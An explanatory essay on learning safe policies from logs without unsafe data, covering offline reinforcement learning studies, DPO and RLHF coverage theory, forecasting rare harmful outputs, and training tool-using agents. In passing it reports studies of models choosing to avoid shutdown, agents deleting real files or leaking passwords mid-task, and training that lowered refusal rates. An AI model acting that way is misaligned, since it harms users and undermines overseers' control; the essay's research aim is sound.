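Two studies seem to disagree about whether a learner can stay safe after training on a log that contains only safe behavior. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner stays safe if its log covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the unsafe data was removed from 17 simulated tasks, leading methods for safe offline learning broke the safety limit on nearly all of them. The studies used different learners and very different limits, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both results also depend on how the log records the moment when somebody steps in, which neither a proof nor an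 algorithm can fix afterwards.

### Why a pessimistic learner stays near its data

A pessimistic learner that plans ahead marks down unlogged actions and any action that leads towards them. Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that such a learner in effect maximises the logged reward subject to a constraint that nobody gave it, which is never to enter a state or take an action outside the log. The policy it learns is then safe with high probability if four conditions hold:

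1. The log covers only safe states.
2. Some policy can complete its runs without leaving the logged states and actions.
3. The learner is pessimistic enough.
4. The log is large enough to make ordinary estimation errors small.

The people who produced the log need not have behaved safely, because an analyst can delete the unsafe states afterwards.

The warehouse cart without a brake meets the second condition, since a cart that always goes slowly only reaches situations that the log covers. As in the earlier calculation, pessimism rules out going fast. A program that imitated the controller would still go fast in 2 percent of runs, because it would copy each action regardless of where the action leads.

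The third condition is demanding. For a run of H decisions with rewards between −1 and 1, the proof limits the chance of ever leaving the log to

(2H + 2) × δ + estimation error.

δ measures how much the learner may stray from the log, and a smaller δ requires more pessimism. The learner must still choose well if the penalty for an unlogged action could be as large as 2H/δ + 2. To keep the chance of leaving the log below 1 percent over ten decisions, δ has to be about 0.00045 and the penalty about 44,000, although the total reward for a run can't exceed 10. Less pessimism may be enough in practice, because this requirement covers the worst case. Li and colleagues show that several existing algorithms can meet the worst-case requirement if their designers make them pessimistic enough.

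### Good behavior from the wrong reward

If keeping to the logged behavior largely determines what a policy does, the reward should matter less than usual. Li and colleagues tested this by training about 16,000 policies. In many of the logs, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

A small grid world shows how a learner can succeed anyway. The correct reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recording stops as soon as a run touches the lava, but a run that reaches the key can stay there until the end. Li and colleagues used the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, which treats whatever follows a recording that ends early as the worst case. It learned to go to the key under all three wrong rewards, while a program that imitated the log failed.

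The log in this example has what Li and colleagues call a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays within the log also performs well under the true reward. They expect this bias wherever people cut bad runs short, because the longest records are then the best ones. Their performance guarantee under wrong rewards requires both this bias and a log that covers what the best policy would do.

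The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm that evaluates each policy using low estimates of its value that still fit the log. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. The cheetah is a two-legged runner whose runs never end early. An expert scores roughly 100.

| Log | Imitation | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one half-trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
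| Hopper, many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, a program rewarded for moving backwards and falling over learned to hop forwards about as well as one with the true reward. The half-trained policy that produced this log stayed up for an average of 457 out of 1,000 possible steps. Policies trained with ATAC stayed up for at least 997 steps under each of the wrong rewards.

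The reward mattered again when the data was more varied. The second hopper log comes from many policies, and with the true reward it produced a better policy than the first log did. With the negated reward, the score fell to 48.1, compared with 91.5 from the narrower log. A varied log contains many ways to stay upright, including poor ones, so the learner needs a correct reward to choose among them. In the cheetah log, every run has the same length, so there is no positive bias like the one falls create, and wrong rewards led to lower scores than plain imitation.

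A careful operator's narrow log may therefore be an advantage when the reward is unreliable. But Li and colleagues warn that if the user doesn't want the system to stay within the log, the bias toward logged behavior may prevent even the right reward from producing the right behavior.

These experiments also used the true reward to tune the algorithms, even when the policies were trained on wrong rewards. For most algorithms, including ATAC, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of the pessimism on each log, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. A warehouse could not do this without letting trial policies drive the cart. Less pessimistic algorithms also did much worse. On a log from a half-trained walking robot, conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method that lowers the values of unlogged actions, scored 81.4 with the true reward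 and 2.0 when every reward was replaced with zero.

### Deleting every costly step

Li and colleagues then tested safety directly on 16 navigation tasks, in which a simulated point robot or car presses buttons, reaches goals, pushes a box or drives in a circle. They deleted every step that had a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI, another strongly pessimistic algorithm, on the remaining steps. They gave neither algorithm any information about safety.

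ATAC kept its average cost within the limit on nine of the 16 tasks, and PSPI did so on six. Li and colleagues compared them with the best specialised method for each task from published results. Those methods, which had the full logs with cost labels, stayed within the limit on seven tasks. Deleting the costly steps and applying ordinary pessimism was therefore about as good as the specialised methods of the time.

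Both algorithms failed on all four circle tasks, with costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit. The robot gets the most reward by following a circle closely, but the circle crosses boundaries on the left and right that the robot must not pass. Li and colleagues suspect that these logs are hard to learn from, because other methods also do poorly on them.

The logs come from a 38-task benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues describe in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They found that many methods fail on these circle tasks but stay within the limit on nearly identical tasks in another simulator. They attribute the difference to the number of decisions per run, which is lower in the other simulator because runs are shorter and each step covers more time.

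Their results also suggest that how unsafe data is deleted matters. One of their baselines imitates only whole runs whose total cost was within the limit. On the easier circle task for the point robot, its cost was 0.16 times the limit and its return was 0.41. ATAC had nearly the same return, 0.40, but its cost was 2.79 times the limit. Across the 16 tasks, imitating safe runs met the limit on 13 and ATAC met it on nine, though imitating safe runs had a lower average return, about 0.23 compared with 0.31.

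A likely reason is that deleting single steps leaves the approach to each violation in the log. The log no longer shows the robot crossing the boundary, but it still shows the robot driving towards it at full speed and earning reward. Deleting the whole run removes the approach too. An operator who stops a cart at the last moment produces the same kind of log as deleting single steps, because every approach is still recorded.

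### When every label says safe

Xue and colleagues used 12 navigation tasks from the same benchmark, excluding the circle tasks, and five tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They removed all unsafe data from the training logs and set aside 100 unsafe samples per task for a check described below.

Xue and colleagues tested three recent methods. FISOR, the feasibility-guided diffusion method, estimates which states are feasible and seeks reward only in those. LSPC learns to generate actions that it estimates to be safe, then searches among them for the most rewarding. CAPS proposes several actions, keeps those whose estimated cost is acceptable, and picks one with a high reward. They then combined each method with their own addition, PROCO. Costs in the table are multiples of the limit, averaged over the 17 tasks.

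| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 0.19 | 1.44 |

FISOR met the limit on all 26 tasks in an earlier comparison, where the logs included unsafe runs. Without those runs, it did worse than plain imitation, which had an average cost of 4.44. FISOR learns about hazards from labels, so when every label is "safe", it treats even infeasible states as feasible. It then optimizes for reward everywhere, limited only by its tendency to stay close to the logged actions.

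A few unsafe records did not solve the problem. When Xue and colleagues restored a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about seven times the limit. With PROCO, it was about three quarters of the limit.

### How PROCO adds the missing hazards

PROCO gets its information about danger from a written description. It works as follows:

1. **Learn how the world moves.** Train seven neural networks on the safe log to predict the next state from the current state and action. Keep the five that predict best on records held out from training.
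2. **Describe the hazard.** Give a language model an explanation of the sensor readings and the safety rule in ordinary words. Ask it to write a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and to be "a little more conservative" than the rule.
3. **Check the program.** It should flag all 100 unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe log. If it doesn't, tell the language model what went wrong and ask again, up to ten times.
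4. **Simulate violations.** Start from logged states, take the current policy's action with some random noise, and predict the next state. Keep only the simulated steps that involve a flagged state.
5. **Estimate the hazard of each action.** Use the relabelled log together with the simulated violations, and assume the worst of the five networks' predictions.
6. **Train the policy.** Run FISOR, CAPS or LSPC on the original log with these hazard estimates in place of its own.

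For step 5, let h(s) be positive if the program flags state s and zero or negative otherwise. PROCO moves the hazard estimate Q(s, a) of each simulated step towards

(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{h(s), max over predicted s′ of min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)},

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The inner minimum assumes that the robot does its best to avoid harm from the next state onwards. The maximum over predictions assumes that the most dangerous of the five predicted next states is the real one.

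In one task, the rule was to keep at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not to touch pillars. The language model's first program flagged only 2 percent of the safe log. Its second flagged 40 percent by marking anything within 0.6 metres of a hazard or 0.75 metres of a pillar. In the third version, the model settled on 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 metres for pillars. In a task with a speed limit, a margin of 5 percent below the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples and a margin of 10 percent caught 99, so the model widened the margin to 15 percent. Speed is recorded only at the end of each step, and the robot may have moved faster in between.

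Flagging states near the hazard also reduces PROCO's dependence on accurate simulation. If the program flagged only actual collisions, the networks might have to predict many steps ahead to find one, and their errors would accumulate. Xue and colleagues simulated one step. When they simulated five, the average cost for FISOR with PROCO rose from 0.60 to 4.41 times the limit, mainly because of the navigation tasks, where the networks predict less accurately.

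Removing parts of PROCO one at a time raised its average cost from 0.60 to 1.27 without the simulated steps, 1.51 without the request for extra caution, and 1.45 without the checks in step 3. These are all much closer to 0.60 than to FISOR's original 10.70, so most of the improvement seems to come from the description of the hazard and not from any single refinement.

Because PROCO uses 100 unsafe samples, it may not work for a warehouse that has never had a fall. The version without checks used neither those samples nor the comparison with the safe log. It met the limit on eight of the 17 tasks, fewer than the 15 with checks but more than any of the original methods. Xue and colleagues also allow a human expert to write the cost program, which would avoid a language model's hallucinations.

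The requirement to flag 10 to 30 percent of the safe log could be a problem when the operator is very careful. A program that correctly flagged only the edge of the ramp would flag just 0.2 percent of the cart's records, so PROCO would require a more cautious program. To reach 10 percent, the program would have to flag places that slow carts pass through safely every day.

PROCO also greatly reduces performance, and some policies trained with it may be safe largely because they accomplish very little. Adding PROCO cut FISOR's average return from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is about the worst result in the log. On one of the button tasks for the car, FISOR with PROCO met the limit with a return of −0.03. CAPS with PROCO had no violations on the simplest goal task for the point robot, but its return was 0.02.

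For the cart, PROCO would need someone to write that the floor ends at the edge of the ramp. The networks would only have to predict that a cart that keeps going at the edge will move past it, and the written rule would classify that position as unsafe. The networks would not have to simulate a fall, which they have never seen. PROCO would add no protection against the drop if nobody mentioned it, and the cart would go slowly unnecessarily if the description mistook a painted line for a drop.

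### How far the two studies really disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the safety limits. The benchmark averages results over three limits of 20, 40 and 80 units per run, where a unit is roughly one step in an unsafe state. This is equivalent to a single limit of 34.29, which Li and colleagues used. Xue and colleagues set the limit at 10.

Twelve of the navigation tasks appear in both studies, so their results can be compared on one scale. The table converts the published figures to cost per run and applies both limits to every method.

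| Method, trained without the unsafe data | Average cost per run | Tasks within 34.29 | Tasks within 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 36 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| PSPI | 37 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.21 |
| CAPS | 38 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| Imitation | 42 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.22 |
| LSPC | 44 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.24 |
| FISOR | 118 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.52 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 8 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 0.09 |

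Under the stricter limit, ATAC and PSPI would have failed on all of these tasks. Their average costs are close to those of CAPS and plain imitation. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their programs separately and may have scaled returns a little differently, but it gives no evidence that the strongly pessimistic algorithms were much safer in practice than imitation.

ATAC meets the looser limit on more tasks than CAPS, although their average costs are similar. This may be partly because Li and colleagues tried four settings per task for ATAC in the simulator and kept the one with the highest reward among those within the limit. Seven of ATAC's nine successes have costs between 82 and 100 percent of the limit, as one would expect from that procedure.

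An average of 36 unsafe steps per run also falls far short of the theorem's guarantee that the policy will almost never visit an unsafe state. The theorem covers ATAC, and Li and colleagues had deleted every unsafe step from the log, so one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. The learner may not have been pessimistic enough, or the log may have been too small for a neural network to learn where the data ended. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the log.

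The choice of algorithm still matters. FISOR, CAPS and LSPC all build on implicit Q-learning, which Li and colleagues tested but did not cover in their proof. On the log from the half-trained hopper, implicit Q-learning kept the robot upright for 539 to 631 steps under the wrong rewards, while ATAC kept it upright for nearly 1,000. Nobody has yet reported results for ATAC or PSPI on the 17 logs from Xue and colleagues, so greater pessimism might do better there than the table suggests.

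Both studies removed unsafe data in ways that left infeasible states in the log, and those states probably caused violations. In theory, a fully pessimistic learner avoids these states because it has no data on what follows them, while a learner that relies on labels does not, because the labels don't mark them as unsafe. In practice, a neural network may estimate the missing values from neighboring states, which in a circle task have high rewards near the boundary.

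For the same reason, a state can be dangerous even if the log contains plenty of data about it. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan present a method that guides a robot back towards densely recorded states, which they equate with safe ones. Their tests measure return on tasks without a cost signal, so they do not show whether densely recorded states are the safe ones. If operators had stopped thousands of carts at the edge, the edge would be densely recorded but still just as dangerous for a cart without an operator.

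### What the log says about a stop

Even with perfect pessimism, what the cart learns depends on how the log represents the end of a run. A programmer has to decide how the learner should handle the operator's 20 stops, and that choice can reverse what the cart does.

| How the log treats the 20 stops | Value of the edge | Value of going fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary end of the run, worth 0 | 0 | 1.8 | Fast |
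| It leaves out the stopped runs | No records | 2.0 | Fast |
| As a point after which anything could happen | −100 | −8.2 | Slow |

Going slowly is worth 1 in every row. The figures leave out the small penalties for having few records, which would not change any of the choices.

In the first row, the learner is as pessimistic as in the third, but all 20 visits to the edge end harmlessly, so nothing in the data indicates danger there. The usual guarantee for pessimism still holds, but for a warehouse where every cart at the edge stops by itself. The second row is worse, because the learner no longer has any information that fast carts slide.

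A moderate penalty for each stop would not help either. Going slowly is better than going fast only if the edge is worth less than −8, so the cart would still go fast if the company subtracted 1 or even 5 for every stop.

Li and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiments. The original hopper logs mark a fall as the end of a run, and a learning program treats that as a state where the robot can remain forever. A robot could then stay within the log by falling over. With the negated reward, falling would even be better for the robot than hopping forward, because it would end the losses from hopping. Before training with wrong rewards, they therefore deleted the steps in which the robot fell. The learner then had no record of what follows a loss of balance, so pessimism made it avoid losing balance.

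Some algorithms perform much worse after this change. With the true reward and an expert's log, implicit Q-learning scored 110.3 on the hopper when the falls were present and 24.3 after Li and colleagues deleted them. On a walking robot's log that mixed half-trained and expert runs, its score fell from 111.0 to 28.0, and CQL's fell from 109.3 to −0.2. ATAC and PSPI scored about the same or slightly better on both logs after the deletion. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable for the weaker algorithms when no run has a marked end. An engineer who recorded stops as unknown and then used one of those algorithms could end up with a policy that barely works.

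Successful runs need the opposite treatment. In several robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues marked a run as finished when the arm reached its goal, while failed runs timed out after 500 steps. The pessimistic learner could then treat success as lasting and failure as leading to the worst outcome. On a task where the arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 92 percent of the time with the negated reward, compared with 58 percent for imitation. The marks supplied information about the goal that the wrong reward lacked. Without them, successful and failed runs would have had the same length, and the log would generally have lost its positive bias.

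It would also be a mistake to treat every unexplained ending as a possible disaster. Suppose that one slow run in ten has no recorded arrival because the shift ended and someone switched off the recorder. If the learner assumed the worst about those runs too, going slowly would be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1,

which is less than the −8.2 for going fast. The learner would then choose to go fast out of caution. To prevent this, the warehouse has to record why each run ended: because the cart arrived, because the recording stopped, or because the operator intervened. Only the last of these should count as unknown danger, and only if the new policy will have to manage without the operator.

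## Does the same problem affect language models trained on recorded conversations?

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of responses that people or other models have rated. These rated responses are also a log with few dangerous examples, because a well-behaved model rarely gives harmful answers.

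| | Conversation | Agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The same, plus the results of earlier tool calls |
| Action | The next words | The next tool call, such as deleting a file |
| Behavior policy | Whoever wrote the recorded responses | The agent that made the recorded runs |
| Log | A fixed set of rated responses | A fixed set of runs |

Most of the theory treats a whole response as one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this a reasonable simplification because each new word changes the state in a known way. A response therefore has no equivalent of the tilted cart, whose state nobody could describe from the log. The logs instead lack certain responses, and prompts that nobody thought to include.

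### What a comparison leaves open

Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method, fits the model to these comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the *reference model* (usually a copy from before this training), β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The formula assumes that a rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference in their rewards), which is called the Bradley–Terry model. It uses β × log(π/π_ref) as the reward.

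This loss includes only the two rated responses. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a request for dangerous instructions, and the log contains only one comparison, where a rater preferred a polite refusal to a curt one.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous instructions (unrated) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
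| DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Both models make the polite refusal ten times as likely as the curt one, so DPO assigns them the same loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which the probability of an unrated response rises from 0 to 0.9 while the loss reaches its minimum.

Training with a loss that permits model B may not produce model B, but something similar happens in real models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. They then used the same kind of training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

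Razin and colleagues trace these failures to pairs of responses that the model represents in similar ways. Training raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, but these changes largely cancel out, and the remaining effect can make a response with the opposite meaning more likely. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than the usual remedy, which adds a term to the loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. The finding is a problem for anyone training on a careful model's log, because two refusals of the same request tend to be alike.

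Later work suggests that the drift is common but not always harmful. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two rated responses and found that it fell gradually during training. The paper argues that the loss itself is at fault, as well as the narrow data coverage that Xu and colleagues had blamed. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step can shift probability to whichever response was already the most likely, which would do no harm if that response was a good refusal.

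Changes to the loss can reduce the drift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested an alternative to DPO that lowered the probabilities of 92,900 preferred summaries less than DPO did. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with an imitation term largely avoided the decline, but the study did not run the same training without the term.

### Fresh responses without fresh ratings

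The older approach, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses the ratings to train a reward model. The language model then writes new responses, and training raises the probability of those the reward model scores highly. A penalty is subtracted from the average score, equal to β times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses. In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.39 for model A and 3.18 for model B, so the penalty separates two models that DPO can't distinguish, without new ratings.

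As *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out, it isn't obvious why the extra steps should help, since both methods start from the same comparisons. Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on coverage. They prove that DPO's guarantee requires *global coverage*, which means the ratio π/π_ref must stay below some number C for every possible policy and response.

Language models can't realistically meet that condition if it is taken literally. They write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. The reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^(−500) or less, so C is at least 10^500.

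In the proof, the reference model covers two of three responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO learns rewards for those two that are each too low by only 0.01. Both responses then lose about 9.5 percent of their probability, and all of it goes to the third response, which is not in the log. RLHF avoids this because its penalty becomes infinite for a response that the reference model would never give. RLHF needs only *local coverage*, meaning that the log covers policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This requirement is weaker, but Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can still be exponentially large for such policies.

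HyPO, a hybrid method, adds the KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh, unrated responses. On a summarising task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 percent, as judged by GPT-4, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4 percent and 69 for DPO. Ordinary RLHF still had a higher win rate than HyPO, so coverage may not account for the whole difference between RLHF and DPO.

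A developer may want DPO to move probability to unrated responses. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, 16 features determined the quality of 100 responses, and the log contained comparisons of only 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. In another simulation, the 500 responses had no features in common, so ratings of one could not be used to predict the quality of the others. DPO still raised the average probability of the unrated responses, without any evidence that they were good. As with the smoothness assumption for the cart, the result depends on whether the rated cases resemble the unrated ones in relevant ways.

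### A stronger penalty

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, which Jiang and Xie considered a weak safeguard. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, which grows with the average of the ratio itself. Its version of DPO, called χPO, differs mainly in replacing log z in the loss with z + log z.

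Let R be the range of possible rewards. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). With the chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limits are 22,026 and 11.

Suppose a learned reward wrongly scores the dangerous instructions at 1 and both refusals at 0. The table shows how likely the dangerous response would be under the best policy for each penalty.

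| Probability in the reference model | With the KL penalty | With the chi-squared penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 0.09% |

The stronger penalty does far better, but 17 percent would still be unacceptable. The penalty limits how far an error can move the model from the reference model, and it works best when the reference model is already very unlikely to cause harm.

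χPO is guaranteed to come close to any policy that the log covers well, which is single-policy coverage. Up to a constant factor, its shortfall in reward is at most

V × e^(2R) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where V limits the differences between the model's implied rewards, C measures the log's coverage of the policy used for comparison, M is the number of candidate models, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of comparisons. This assumes a well-chosen β. The number of comparisons required therefore grows with e^(4R), a factor of about 55 when R is 1 and about 490 million when R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model. If one response is so much worse that raters almost always reject it, their choices reveal little about how much worse it is. Severe harm is that kind of case.

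The theorem also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the log. Barla, Nevali and colleagues argue in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) that this is often false. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ratings, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. Their method, PEPO, doesn't need those probabilities. It splits the log into parts, trains a separate model on each, and favors responses that all the models give a reasonable probability.

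Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of prompts. A Llama model trained with PEPO beat the original model 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for χPO. With a Mistral model, PEPO won 87.2 percent of the time and χPO 82.8 percent. But the proof covers only *tabular* problems, in which the learner treats every prompt and response separately. Even for one prompt with 1,000 possible responses, the proof requires 59 models at 95 percent confidence, while two or three were enough in the experiments. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any similar method can have such a guarantee for general models when the source of the responses is unknown. As with other ensembles, the models may also share a mistake about a hazard missing from the log.

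*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is enough with an ordinary KL penalty and no added pessimism. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues more directly, but they measure success by reward alone, whereas the later proof includes the KL penalty in the objective. The proof also relies on the penalty to keep the ratio π/π_ref bounded, and that bound can be the 22,026 calculated above.

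It is also unclear how much the choice of loss matters in practice. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring variant listed was 4.1 percentage points above DPO's 49.8 percent, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, a mathematics test with five runs per method can't show whether a variant prevents rare harmful responses.

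If raters can judge new responses during training, the log's coverage can improve. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that a learner with a fixed log needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C measures coverage and ε is the acceptable error. DPO with repeated rounds of new ratings needs about C × log(1/ε). If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the learner with a fixed log needs roughly 10 million comparisons and DPO with new ratings needs roughly 4,600, ignoring constant factors.

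Both figures still include C, because the first round has to contain some useful information. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of training is limited to what the model produces. If a model gives a harmful response once in a billion attempts, raters will probably never see it.

### Forecasting outputs that nobody has seen

A developer may still need to know how often such responses will occur once millions of people use the model. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful output, the rate could still be up to 0.3 percent by the rule of three, or 300 harmful outputs in 100,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how likely each query was to produce the harmful output, even if it didn't. They call this the *elicitation probability*, p.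 For a specific sentence, they calculate p from the probability the model gives each token. For a broader kind of output, they sample many responses to the same query and count how many are of that kind.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find 1/n, the fraction of test queries that scored at least as high.
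3. Fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b.
4. Put in the number of queries expected after release as n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line means that every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a p of 10^(−6), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, p will be about 0.2 percent for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7 percent for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5 percent for the worst in a million. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but ten points from a small test may not yet lie on it.

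Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, although 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the fitted line.

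Most of those forecasts concerned one exact sentence per substance. In a smaller test, the researchers counted any response containing a key detail of the instructions, and the average logarithmic error was only 0.17.

They also tested for misaligned actions, such as avoiding being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs and gave each assistant multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where every assistant in the small sample had at most a 50% chance of choosing the misaligned answer. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in a real job.

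Even if each query is unlikely to elicit a harmful output, the total risk can be high. The chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits one. For a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million probability, this chance is about 63 percent.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. It can therefore help when dangerous queries are possible but too rare to appear in a small test (a practical violation of overlap), but not when the test could never have contained them, for example because they depend on a tool added later. It also forecasts only how often the model will do something, without estimating the resulting damage. The equivalent for the cart would forecast how often the operator fails to press stop, but not the chance of a fall.

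### What is different about text

Jones and colleagues could measure events that had never happened because a language model's probabilities can be calculated directly. No one can do this for the warehouse's operator. A developer can also easily have a model write a dangerous answer a thousand times in private, without anyone acting on it. It is therefore much easier to investigate a response that is missing from the logs than a fall that is missing from them.

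Pretraining also gives a language model an advantage over a learner trained only on its log. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that later training can succeed only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good responses, and that learning to predict text tends to produce such a model. The pretraining text also describes many hazards, which is why a language model could write usable cost functions for robots whose logs contained no accidents.

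A model may know about a hazard and still fail to act on it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) deals with agents that miss a danger because the evidence is spread over a long conversation. The method takes a recorded run up to the moment before the agent's next action and gives the same model a condensed version that makes the evidence easier to see. It samples several actions from the model, checks them, and trains the model to produce the safe ones when given the original version. The method can therefore use logs that don't contain the safe action, without the agent having to carry out a dangerous one.

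A model can learn general facts from its pretraining, such as that carts fall off loading docks, but not local facts, such as whether this particular ramp ends at a dock.

### Agents that act on real systems

Sampling a language model's outputs is no longer harmless when those outputs are executed as commands. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a chat model can cause harm only through a user, whereas an agent can cause it directly. For example, an agent may delete real files by running an unfamiliar script to find out what the script does.

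Developers therefore have reason to train agents from logs, but ordinary logs contain little information about harm. In *AgentBrew*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train tool-using agents from a single batch of raw runs, without a simulator or an automatic check of success. For each run, their method infers an instruction that fits what the run achieved, then gives more weight to the actions that reveal most about that instruction. This recovers useful training data from runs that a filter for success would discard. It could also be risky if nobody screens the runs for harm, because a run that deleted the wrong folder might become a good example of how to delete that folder.

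*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) shows how much work it can take to add hazards on purpose. Its training data for agents that operate a computer included 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks. To teach safe behavior, the researchers built 914 tasks with planted risks, covering five types of hazard. They kept the 460 runs in which the agent both recognised the risk and finished the task safely, and added 81 examples of refusal, so about one in five examples in the final set dealt with danger. These records resemble the operator's 20 stops at the edge because they show the right action in a dangerous situation but not the consequences of the wrong one.

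*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two methods that learn from bad runs. One trains on failed runs marked as failures, and the other pairs an agent's failures with its successes for DPO. But a successful run can still be harmful. If an agent leaks a password while completing its task, and the log records only completion, the run would be recorded as a success.

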